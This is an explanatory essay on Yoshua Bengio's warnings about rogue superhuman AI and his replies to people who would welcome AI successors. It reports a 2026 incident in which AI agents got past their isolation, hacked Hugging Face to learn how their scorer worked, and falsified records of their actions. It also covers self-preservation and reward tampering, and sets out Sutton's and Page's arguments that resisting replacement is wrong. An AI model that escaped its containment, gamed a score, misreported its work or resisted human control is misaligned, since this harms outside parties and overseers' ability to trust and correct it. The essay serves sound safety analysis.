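# Yoshua Bengio's warnings against AI that could replace humans, and his replies to those who would accept it

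## Bengio's change of mind and the people who welcome AI successors

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist in Montreal, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing) and a founder of deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that underlies today's AI. Since 2023 he has argued that AI more capable than people could end human control over the future, or end human life. Many in his field have thought this danger remote, while a smaller number think it is real but don't much mind. One of them is Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Bengio answered that anyone who builds machines with goals of their own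 is playing dice with humanity's future, a phrase that gave Lovely's interview *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"* its title.

People who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity have recently come to be called "successionists", a convenient term, though Bengio's main posts do not use it. Both sides also use several other terms. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts to achieve goals, rather than only answering questions. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task. Misalignment is a mismatch between what people intend an AI to do and what it actually pursues. A self-preservation goal is a drive to keep operating. People might deliberately build this goal into an AI, the AI might pick it up by imitating human writing, or it might arise because an AI that is switched off cannot achieve its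 other goals. Roughly, Bengio fears a superintelligent agent that has such a goal and escapes human control.

### How Bengio changed his mind

Bengio did not always fear AI that could replace humans. For most of a career that began in 1986, he treated intelligence as a puzzle in pure science, on the hypothesis that a few simple principles might explain it, much as a few principles explain a good deal of physics. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so much less capable than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought that machines that far off would probably work quite differently from current ones, which made it hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for them. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019),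 a book about the danger of misalignment, before it was published. In an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but carried on as before, "looking the other way" from the possibility of catastrophe.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, however, he had concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language, which neither he nor many others had expected, and that they could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4, which followed in the spring of 2023, reasoned visibly better. Bengio thought that probably nothing fundamental had changed in the design, only the amount of computing power, the training data and the length of training. Deliberate reasoning was the ability he had thought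 missing, and he had spent more than two years on a training method that might supply it. Since scale alone seemed to be narrowing the gap already, and work like his own might close the rest, he shortened his forecast from decades to centuries to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Two other considerations made this shorter forecast alarming to Bengio. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, had argued that AI would not stop at the human level, because digital machines can pass on what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can. Bengio puts the rate of human speech at 39 bits a second. And a program called AutoGPT had shown how easily someone could turn a chat model into an agent acting on the internet. Bengio signed the open letter that asked for more caution about systems stronger than GPT-4, read further in AI safety, and concluded that "we do not yet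 know how to make an AI agent controllable". Most of his later work depends on this conclusion.

Much of the post concerns motive. Bengio wrote that researchers find it painful to think their life's work may do great harm, so they take comfort in reassuring arguments. He added that his own new views might be biased too. Bengio (2026) was harder on himself in an open letter to employees of the leading AI companies, published in *Transformer*. He described his earlier attitude as "motivated reasoning" and said he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

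Bengio's change of mind proves nothing about machines, but his forecast bears on the argument, and Sutton had made a similar one eight years earlier. In *Creating Human-level AI*, the slides for a 2015 talk, Sutton put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it never comes. Bengio's revised range runs from 2028 to 2043. Both men took seriously the prospect of powerful AI within decades, but they drew opposite conclusions about what people should do.

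### The prediction that succession will happen

Successionists tend to conflate three claims: a prediction that AI will take over from humanity, a value judgement that this would be good or at least no tragedy, and a rule of conduct that trying to prevent it is wrong. These claims are logically independent. A historian may predict a war without welcoming it, and someone may admire a possible successor to humanity while thinking people are entitled to refuse it.

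Sutton has stated the prediction most carefully. In the 2015 slides, he starts from the premise that people are biological machines. If they are, he argues, somebody will eventually reverse-engineer them and then improve on the design with materials that evolution never had. Unless humanity destroys itself first, economic incentives will push towards human-level and then superhuman AI, and nobody will be able to forbid or control it because too much value is at stake and too many independent actors are involved. He put the probability at about 90%.

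By September 2025, when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the argument had four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

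Without a common authority, nobody can halt the research. But the research by itself leads only to superintelligence. Succession follows only with the last step, from intelligence to power. Sutton repeated the four points at a conference in Shanghai the same month. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he described the last one as a natural flow of power to the most intelligent agents.

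Sutton's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. He calls succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable, so a future in the hands of our own technologically enhanced descendants would satisfy it, and he gives no date. His conclusion also doesn't settle whether succession would be good, and both he and Patel treated that question as open. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, then spent the rest of the conversation arguing that people should try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton allowed that the possible outcomes range from good to bad.

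### The judgement that succession would be good

Sutton nevertheless encourages people to think well of the change. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, he argues, and building one would be a triumph in that effort. He also asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe rather than the human one. He told Patel that the most interesting things in the universe so far have been plants, animals and people, replicators that can copy themselves without understanding what they copy. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Designed minds would be different, because their makers would understand them and could therefore change them in new ways and at new speeds, and could let them design other minds. Sutton ranks this transition with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life, and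 thinks humanity should be proud to bring it about.

Sutton appeals to continuity when he addresses the possibility that people might disappear. He says it is up to us whether we regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers, and that if they are our offspring, their achievements are something to celebrate. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he told Jacobin; human understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans". This view is easier to hold because he thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", as he put it in the Patel interview, where he also observed that people who think otherwise will naturally be more suspicious of change. But he grants that succession may turn out badly, so he cannot be claiming that every successor would be an improvement. His position is better read as advice about the attitude to take towards something he thinks is coming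 anyway. He ended the Shanghai speech by recommending "courage, pride and a sense of adventure", and he recommends the same three in the abstract for *The future of AI*, a lecture at the University of California, Los Angeles (Sutton, 2026).

Google co-founder Larry Page seems to have gone further, though his view is known through other people's accounts. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes Page arguing passionately that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* repeats the passage from a Wall Street Journal essay that quotes it. At least as others remember the conversation, Page was making a claim about value when he called this step "desirable", and he did not allow for bad outcomes as Sutton does.

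Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs an AI market research business, would welcome only some AI successors. He thinks the moral aim of advanced AI is to create a "worthy successor", a mind so powerful and wise that people would be glad to have it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces this definition from a report on a symposium that Faggella held in a San Francisco mansion. Under this definition, a successor is worthy only if a person who understood it would choose it, even if it is more intelligent than humans or has already won out over them.

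Faggella wants humanity to have a successor because he thinks consciousness, the capacity for experience and for moral value, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and generate kinds of bliss and moral value that no human can imagine, then insisting on the old torch would mean caring more about the carrier than the flame. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a talk in New York in September 2025 where he made this argument and told the audience that the alternative was to tie all moral aspirations forever "to 23 chromosomes". If consciousness is what matters, replacing humanity with a brilliant machine that has no experience would be a catastrophe on Faggella's own terms.

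Faggella has discussed the idea with a wide range of people. His podcast, The Trajectory, ran a series on which posthuman intelligences, in the words of his *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, "deserve to steer the future". Sutton was a guest in August 2024, in an episode named after his thesis, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024). Bengio has also been a guest, in a separate series about preferable and non-preferable futures.

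### The claim that resisting is wrong

Page's contribution to the subject is mostly the word "speciesist". He accused Elon Musk of being one at a birthday party for Musk, after Musk argued that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans entirely. The story comes from Musk, who, as Fortune (2023) notes, gave his account of the disagreement to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. The year is uncertain, since Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, following Isaacson, gives 2013 and Vox gives 2015.

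The accusation still rests on an argument. A racist gives a person's interests less weight because of a trait that has no moral importance, and the philosophers who coined the term "speciesism" said the same of people who discount the suffering of animals. If a digital mind could think, feel and value as we do, or more richly, preferring humans simply because they are human would look like the same mistake. On this view, restraining digital minds would be an injustice to them, which is consistent with Tegmark's report that Page held such restraint to be wrong.

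Sutton reaches a similar conclusion by considering slavery. His 2015 slides define a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not for coercion. Slavery is wrong, and Sutton adds that it also fails in the long run, because the relationship is inherently adversarial and superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. He proposes sharing power instead. He expects AIs to compete and cooperate with people, as other people do, and wants to build legal, political and cultural mechanisms that make this go well. Sutton acknowledges that "conventional humans will be less important", and he asks his audience to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their circle of empathy.

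Sutton developed the theme at a University of Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who should have the authority to define them. People with different goals manage to live together without perfect agreement, and he saw no reason why people and AIs could not. He did not want every system to have the freedom to hold different goals (a self-driving car can remain a tool), but he thought some AIs might be more like citizens. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, also on stage, said there were virtually no examples in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton replied that the purpose of his approach was to avoid dominance.

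Sutton also has a political reason to distrust any plan to settle the long-run future from one centre: different people will want different futures and will fight over them. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and that people do better to work on their own lives and families, over which they have some control. In the 2026 lecture he opposes centralised control of both people and AI based on fear or safety, and calls for decentralised cooperation instead.

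By 2025, though, he had added a qualification that does not fit easily with the 2023 slogan. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this very important. If taken seriously, the qualification gives people who do not want a successor some standing to decline one. Faggella's condition has a comparable effect, because anyone who would welcome only a worthy successor has good reason to join those resisting an unworthy one. Page, as others report him, is the only one of the three who holds, without any such reservation, that resistance is wrong.

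### The movement in 2026

In May 2026, Vox described a subculture that has grown well beyond these three men. Its members not only accept AI successors but argue that it is wrong to align AIs with human values, as most AI companies say they are trying to do, because AIs could become our moral superiors. The subculture has grown partly through effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. E/acc holds that the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems and that people should speed this process up as much as they can. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who heads the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, has invested in Verdon's company.

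The size of the movement is hard to judge. Vox calls the view highly influential and denies that it is fringe, while the Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot quotes calls it a niche position with influential believers. Vox's main evidence is the guest list at Faggella's New York symposium, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help to shape US policy on AI. But not everyone who attended agreed with the view. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed. Vox also cites as evidence a post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", but that shows little more than a taste for racing. Vox also opposes the movement, and its article calls for a new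 humanism before the successionists win.

The people in the room also disagreed with one another. Some were transhumanists, who want humanity to continue in an improved form, with longer lives, enhanced minds and eventually minds uploaded to computers. Others were posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind. A biologist hoped AI would work out how to merge with people and then direct its own evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it was acceptable if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would in that sense live on.

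## Bengio's argument that superhuman AI could turn against people

Sutton and Bengio both hold that people are biological machines and infer that somebody could build a machine more intelligent than any person, but they disagree about what would happen next. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023), Bengio argues that such a machine could be a "potentially rogue AI", his term for an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humans. An AI could meet this definition without ever hurting anybody.

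### From brains to rogue AI

Few scientists dispute the premise about brains. Bengio writes that rejecting it would require believing in a supernatural ingredient in intelligence or denying computational functionalism, the view that intelligence and even consciousness consist of causal relations and computations, whatever material carries them out. His argument depends only on the part of functionalism about intelligence. Someone can doubt that a computer will ever feel anything and still accept that it could plan, persuade and write software better than a person, and those abilities are enough to make it dangerous.

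His next premise is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because digital machines have advantages over brains. A program can copy itself onto every computer it can reach and pool what all the copies learn. Engineers already exploit this when they train one large network across many machines. Computers can also read the whole internet fairly quickly, which no person could do in a lifetime. They can use far more power too, with a cluster of 10,000 chips running on about a million watts and a brain on about 12. Bengio concedes that evolution has given brains some learning tricks that engineers have yet to reproduce. This does little to weaken his premise, which concerns a machine that already learns as well as a person.

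Given both premises, somebody could build a superintelligence that sets and pursues goals. Engineers already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, and Bengio sees no reason why this should stop working for more intelligent systems. People would probably state the goals in ordinary language, as they do with chatbots. Almost anyone could then give such a machine a malicious goal, and the machine might misunderstand a harmless one.

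Bengio concludes that such a superintelligence is potentially rogue unless its goals guarantee that it will avoid harming humanity. He gives the example of an AI whose makers ask it to fix climate change. If they have not made clear what counts as harm, the AI might, without hating people, design a virus that kills much of the population, since people are the main obstacle to a solution.

Bengio grants that harm may be possible without being likely, and that researchers may learn to align such systems. But he says that nobody has learned to do it yet, after more than two decades of work, and that a large difference in power may magnify a slight misalignment. The second point is stronger, because nobody can guarantee the values of a person or a government either. In a follow-up, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023), Bengio argues that people mostly survive one another's bad intentions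 because their intellects are roughly comparable and many weak people can combine against a strong one, as they do in a democracy. These limits might not hold for a superintelligence.

So far the argument establishes a possibility fairly securely, but largely because the definition requires only that an AI "could" cause a catastrophe, which is true of almost any autonomous superintelligence. How much anyone should worry depends on how a dangerous one might come about.

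### How one might come about

Bengio thinks the quickest way for superhuman AI to turn against people is for someone to build a rogue AI on purpose. He mentions anger at injustice, hatred, cults and psychosis as motives, and valuing intelligence above humanity might be another. People with such motives have always existed, but they have rarely had the means to kill on a vast scale. A nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of capital and expertise to build and destroys one city or region, whereas anyone with suitable hardware could follow a published recipe for a rogue AI. Safety training would not necessarily stop them, since users found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within months.

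Careful builders could also produce a rogue AI by accident, through instrumental goals, which are subgoals that help with almost any other goal, such as self-preservation and gaining knowledge and control. An AI might therefore turn most of the planet into computing equipment to do better at some innocent task. Competition makes this more likely, because armies and companies may find that more autonomous systems perform better. Bengio cites Stuart Russell's example of gorillas, which people are driving towards extinction as a side effect of pursuing unrelated goals.

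Another danger is reward tampering, in which an AI learns to control its own reward. Bengio calls this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal could press a lever to send a pleasurable current into its own brain, and kept pressing until it died of hunger or thirst. He worries that the AI would do anything to keep the reward coming, and that its original instructions, including any rule against harming people, would become insignificant by comparison. He compares such an AI to a corporation. Society wants useful products from companies but tells them to maximise profit within the law, because profit is easier to measure. A powerful company can find loopholes in the law or lobby to change it, and so influence the rules meant to govern its behaviour.

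This can spread without anyone planning it. Thousands of researchers and hackers make small changes to AI systems, users keep whatever works best, and developers copy one another's successes. Bengio thinks this resembles natural selection and would favour systems that are more autonomous and better at deceiving people. The makers of such a system might not notice if it made its own survival its main goal.

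Finally, some researchers want to create beings like themselves, with emotions, a human appearance or consciousness. Bengio thinks this is a serious mistake. He argues that evolution had to give animals a strong survival instinct, which was tolerable while no single animal had massive destructive power. He wants AI without such an instinct, and preferably without agency at all. Sutton hopes people will regard AIs as their offspring, but Bengio sees AI's resemblance to humans as a large part of the danger.

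### Putting a number on the risk

The FAQ begins with a poll that breaks the argument into events whose probabilities experts can estimate separately. Bengio combines the answers in a formula:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

All four terms assume that governments make no relevant change to the rules:

- PA is the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
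- PB is the probability, given A, that someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something whose success would be catastrophic.
- PC is the probability, given A, that someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong self-preservation goal.
- PD is the probability, given A and at least one of B and C, that existing defensive measures will prevent a catastrophe.

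The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, and the last is the chance that the defences fail. If, purely for illustration, PA is 0.6, PB 0.3, PC 0.4 and PD 0.7, the chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, so the chance of at least one is 0.58. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.58 × 0.3, or about 10%.

The formula treats B and C as independent once A is true. They probably aren't, because cheap, loosely guarded superhuman AI would make both malice and carelessness more dangerous. But the resulting error is small. If malicious use occurred only alongside a dangerous accident of design, the risk in the example would fall to about 7%, and if the two never occurred together, it would rise to about 13%. The value of PD matters far more, since the risk is 3.5% when PD is 0.9 and 24% when it is 0.3.

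Bengio advises averaging the whole product over the range of expert answers, which can give a different result from multiplying the average answers. For example, two experts might both accept the values for B and C above, but one gives A a probability of 0.9 and the defences a 0.4 probability of holding, while the other gives A a probability of 0.3 and is certain the defences would hold. Their average answers are still 0.6 and 0.7, but their average estimate of the risk is about 16%. People who expect powerful AI soon may also trust the defences least, in which case multiplying the averages understates the danger.

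PB and PC also depend on how many people have access to the technology. If 1,000 actors each have a 0.1% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Restricting access to one actor lowers the chance to 0.1%, a reduction by a factor of about 630. This supports Bengio's remark that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much.

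The remark doesn't hold for every starting number of actors. With 10,000 such actors, a release is almost certain. A thousandfold cut leaves ten actors and a chance of about 1%, so the risk falls only a hundredfold. The calculation also assumes that the people who lose access are no safer than those who keep it. A ban may deter careful companies but miss a determined fanatic, while good vetting might reduce the risk more than the calculation suggests. Bengio wants international organisations to develop the most powerful systems, with committees rather than individuals deciding what to ask of them. He rejects constant government surveillance of everybody as a way to prevent a rogue AI, because an authoritarian government would put its own power first and might persuade itself to make disastrous decisions.

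### Would other AIs protect people?

In the May 2023 argument, a superintelligence faces unaided humans. But by the time anyone could build a rogue AI, people would presumably have other very capable AIs to help them, perhaps in much greater numbers. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) includes the thesis that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence". Anyone who expects strong AI defenders should choose a high value for PD, but D mentions only "existing defensive measures", which, read literally, excludes such defenders.

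Bengio accepts much of this. He thinks AI could help detect new diseases, protect computer networks and track fraud, and that a large and varied group of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help against a rogue one. But he disputes the assumption that such a group will be available when people need it. One reason is that the defenders have to be safe, and researchers do not yet know how to ensure that. A defender with the same hidden faults as the attacker might be no help.

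The defenders might also be too weak. Bengio worries most about somebody finding an improvement in the algorithms and applying it with the enormous computing power already available. One system might then become far more capable than people, or than every other AI. Its handlers would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and no defender could match it. Bengio allows that society could adapt if progress were slow enough, so this reply depends on the pace of progress. It would also be much weaker if several developers stayed close together.

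Some weapons, however, may favour the attacker even when both sides have equally good AI. Bengio points out that a virus could destroy humanity despite having essentially no intelligence. An attacker with an engineered virus could prepare in secret and would need to succeed only once. The defenders would have to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, make a treatment and get it to billions of people while the disease spread. AI might design a vaccine in days, but manufacturing and administering it would still take time. Among other defences, Bengio suggests making it harder for unregistered buyers to order synthetic biology products, which does not require superhuman AI.

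Cyberattacks are a less clear case. Bengio notes that current defences are designed for a single piece of code that a person has carefully written, while an AI might launch a vast number of different ones at once. But defenders with similar AI could look for the same weaknesses and repair them first. Switching the machine off, the simplest defence, may also fail. A rogue AI might gain power too quickly or quietly for anyone to react, or leave copies of itself elsewhere, and people who depended on its services might fight to keep it running.

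Bengio still sees a role for AI defenders, and proposes that an international organisation build a safe superhuman AI to help protect people from rogue ones. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about timing. He wants trustworthy defenders to exist before dangerous systems do, while his critics are more willing to assume that the defenders will arrive in time. The objection exposes a real gap in the formula, but anyone who relies on the objection also has to explain where trustworthy defenders will come from.

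### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2023 Bengio acknowledged that he was writing about machines that did not exist, but by September 2026 he had real misbehaviour to explain. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traces it to how companies train their models. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means that it behaves as if it did, much as people say a plant seeks sunlight. The explanation does not require the system to be conscious.

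Training has two stages. A model first learns to imitate human writing, and because people write in pursuit of goals, it picks up patterns that reflect those goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for reasoning correctly about problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software tools, and giving responses that human raters would approve of. After training, the model keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that would earn those rewards, so Bengio expects the misbehaviour to become more serious as AI improves, unless developers change the training method.

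He uses this account to explain why AIs flatter people, since raters prefer flattery to unwelcome truth, and why some appear to protect themselves when they discover that a newer version will replace them. In his 2023 argument, Bengio worried that researchers would deliberately give AIs human-like drives, but on this account imitation can reinforce such drives without anyone choosing them.

One case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on six days' work at the company by two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack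 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had received impossible tasks because of an oversight in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

This is close to what Bengio had predicted about instrumental goals and reward tampering. Nobody asked for the attack, and the agents' reasoning showed that they recognised it as outside their task. They broke into another company to understand the scorer so that they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. But during the period METR examined, they never found a general way to beat the scorer, so they never reached the condition Bengio feared most, in which an AI controls its own reward and defends that control against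 people.

The incident also gives some support to his premise about the advantages of digital minds. METR concluded that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work. The agents worked together by passing messages, which is much slower than the direct sharing of learned information that Bengio had in mind.

The evidence for self-preservation is weaker. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group, and several ended their own runs this way. Bengio explains cooperation by overlapping goals, which fits agents that were all trying to fool the same scorer. It fits less well with an observation by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who writes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that agents often helped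 their peers even when this did nothing for their own task. One researcher suggested to METR that earlier training in collaboration might be responsible. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so Bengio's causal account remains a set of hypotheses, which is how he presents it.

The agents seldom held one another back, and this matters most for the dispute about AI defenders. Of the 533 already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation*. METR also had far too much material to read unaided, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they could not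 rule out that it had misled them. This supports Bengio's condition that defenders must first be trustworthy. Ordinary defences partly worked, since Hugging Face cut off the agents' access within days. But in the cases METR saw, the agents were falsifying records to fool an automated scorer and made no special effort to deceive people.

Cotra feels the incident is "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. A reader of her essay proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. Scientific American takes a similar view of several recent incidents, arguing that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage". It quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who connects the incidents with the unexpected shortcuts that AI systems have long found.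 This explanation counts against the idea that the agents already had ambitions of their own, but Bengio's argument about instrumental goals doesn't require such ambitions. However, killing people would be a far more extreme step than breaking into a company, and METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

Bengio presented the incidents to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 as part of an "unprecedented threat". In his formula, they are mainly evidence about PC. A leading developer gave its agents a task, and they attacked an outside company, which the developer had not intended. This makes 0.4 look low for more capable systems under similar management. Raising PC to 0.9 and keeping the other illustrative values the same increases the risk from about 10% to about 17%. Even with PC at 1, the risk in the example would be only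 18%. The incident is no evidence about PB, since nobody gave the agents a malicious goal, and it did not test whether competition selects for rogue systems. The rest of the uncertainty is in PA and PD, and the incident provides little evidence about whether people could stop a superintelligence, because the company could still disconnect these agents.

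## Bengio's replies to those who would accept replacement

Bengio treats successionists mainly as a source of risk, because they have a motive to build a rogue AI. His posts of May and June 2023 touch on this only indirectly. In the FAQ, he warns that designing AI in our image would give it a self-preservation goal and amount to creating a new species.

Later that year Bengio named Sutton twice. One occasion was a public reply to Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and had called on scientists who do not believe in AI extinction scenarios to speak up. Bengio replied that people like Sutton seemed to want humans to welcome their future overlords, and might give AI the gift of self-preservation. A method for making AI safe would therefore not be enough, because somebody could decline to use it. The other occasion was an interview that autumn with Lovely, who was reporting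 the Jacobin article.

In July 2024, Bengio returned to the idea of a gift in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, attributing it to a small minority who would welcome AI overlords, "maybe because they value intelligence over humanity". Futurism reported that he told CNBC the same year that such people are "a fringe" but can have a lot of power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds that some of them may see replacement as a natural step in evolution and may want to release a self-preserving AI.

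These remarks are short, and most describe a danger without arguing with anybody. Bengio makes his fuller arguments against other opponents, such as people who expect AI to be kind or who think it is too late to regulate. Many of these arguments also apply to successionists, though some would persuade only readers who already care whether humanity survives.

### Who may decide

When Lovely asked about Page's charge of speciesism, Bengio said it gave him the creeps and was "exactly what I'm afraid of". He wanted the law to treat such projects as it treats human cloning. He told Lovely that the crime would be to create, or work towards creating, AI systems that could overpower people and "have their own self interest by design".

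This definition is narrower than it first sounds. It excludes companies that want powerful AI but do not mean it to have interests of its own. Bengio told Lovely that, with care, their bet on machines that are both safe and powerful "might be reasonable". According to Lovely's summary of the interview, Bengio wants to criminalise Page's "aspirations", but expressing an opinion, such as calling Elon Musk a speciesist, would not break this law. The law also would not cover an AI that acquired a self-preservation goal by accident. The words "work towards" are ambiguous, because a researcher who studies how agents form long-term goals might be helping to build such a system or to prevent one.

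Bengio had already mentioned cloning in the FAQ, along with genetic design and nuclear material, as an area of science where societies accept limits. The comparison also helps him answer the charge of speciesism, though he does not spell this out. A human clone would have a person's full rights, and a ban on cloning does not suggest otherwise. Similarly, someone can oppose making AI successors without thinking that a digital mind would be worth less than a human one, so the charge fails. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because cloning a person requires a pregnancy, while anyone can copy a program.

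The proposal rests on a view about who should decide. In the July 2024 post, Bengio asks whether company heads or democratically chosen governments should decide when a powerful AI is too dangerous to publish, and he thinks the answer is obvious to anyone who believes in democracy. In the FAQ, he wants a large and diverse group of people to decide which systems anyone should develop. On this view, a few people who favor succession would have no right to decide for everyone else, however good their reasons.

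Sutton could answer that nobody has ever had this kind of control. Every generation changes the world for the next without asking it, and inventors do not put their inventions to a vote. A majority that forbids digital minds also imposes its wishes on the minority who want them, and majorities have often been wrong about whose interests count. But refusing a successor is easier to reverse than building one. If people refuse this century, their grandchildren can still build one, whereas people may be unable to take power back from a superintelligence. So even somebody who expects to favour succession in the end has a reason to be cautious. Sutton himself concedes much of the point by saying that change should be voluntary.

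Delaying advanced AI could also delay medical advances, however. Bengio writes that medical breakthroughs that quickly doubled life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everyone dying, and that it may be better to "find the cure for cancer a bit later", though people who would die of cancer in the meantime might disagree. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling even a 1% chance of extinction "not acceptable". That is too strict as a general rule, because a world without advanced AI also faces risks from war and disease, and AI might reduce some of them. The useful comparison is between going ahead now and going ahead later with better safeguards.

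To show that the risk is not negligible, Bengio also cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability to AI causing extinction-level harm. That figure may persuade someone who doubts the danger, but a committed successionist disputes that the outcome would be harmful.

### Would AI keep a bargain?

Sutton hopes that people and AIs will cooperate under shared institutions, but Bengio thinks a bargain between them might not last. In the July 2024 post, he argues that deals between countries or people work only when neither side can be confident enough of defeating the other. Two nuclear powers can keep the peace because each knows that an attack could lead to its own destruction. Once one side finds a way to win safely, the agreement no longer protects the other.

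A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an AI cares only about its own survival. Let p be its chance of winning a conflict with people, and q the chance that people will eventually switch it off if it keeps the peace. It survives a conflict with probability p and survives the peace with probability 1 − q, so it does better by fighting when

p > 1 − q

If q is 5%, the AI will keep the bargain until it is more than 95% sure of winning. The bargain may hold for a long time while AI is weak or needs people to run its power stations. But p rises as AI becomes more capable, and advances in robotics would remove its need for human labour. Bengio expects that a self-preserving AI would have a clear incentive to get rid of people once it no longer needed them.

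Sutton's best answer is to lower q. If, as he argues, coercion turns AIs into adversaries, giving them a secure place in society should make fighting less attractive. With q at 0.1%, an AI would need to be more than 99.9% sure of winning for fighting to be worthwhile. But a superintelligence might be that sure, and q reaches zero only when people can no longer switch the AI off, at which point their safety would depend entirely on its goodwill.

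The calculation leaves out any affection the AI might have for people and anything it might gain from working with them. It also leaves out other AIs, which might punish an AI that broke its word. Such punishment would fit Sutton's hope for decentralised cooperation, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seldom restrained one another.

Bengio and colleagues consider encouraging examples from nature, such as species that cooperate and predators that would starve if they hunted their prey to extinction. But they think invasive species are a closer comparison, since companies are designing AI to do what people do, and so to occupy the same niche. In the FAQ, Bengio also points to the other hominids, and to more than 900 species that have disappeared in the past 500 years. Many of these examples involve neglect rather than the extermination that Agüera y Arcas thought was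 so rare, but neglect can also wipe out the weaker side.

Still, the balance-of-power argument is about whether people would be safe. Someone who thinks biological extinction is not the point, as Sutton did when he spoke to Jacobin, would find no reason in it to resist replacement.

### What a successor would inherit

Bengio can answer Faggella more easily, because Faggella would welcome only a worthy successor, and somebody would have to know how to make one. Bengio and his colleagues would like future AIs to be benevolent, as most people are, but they do not think anyone knows how to make them so with current training methods.

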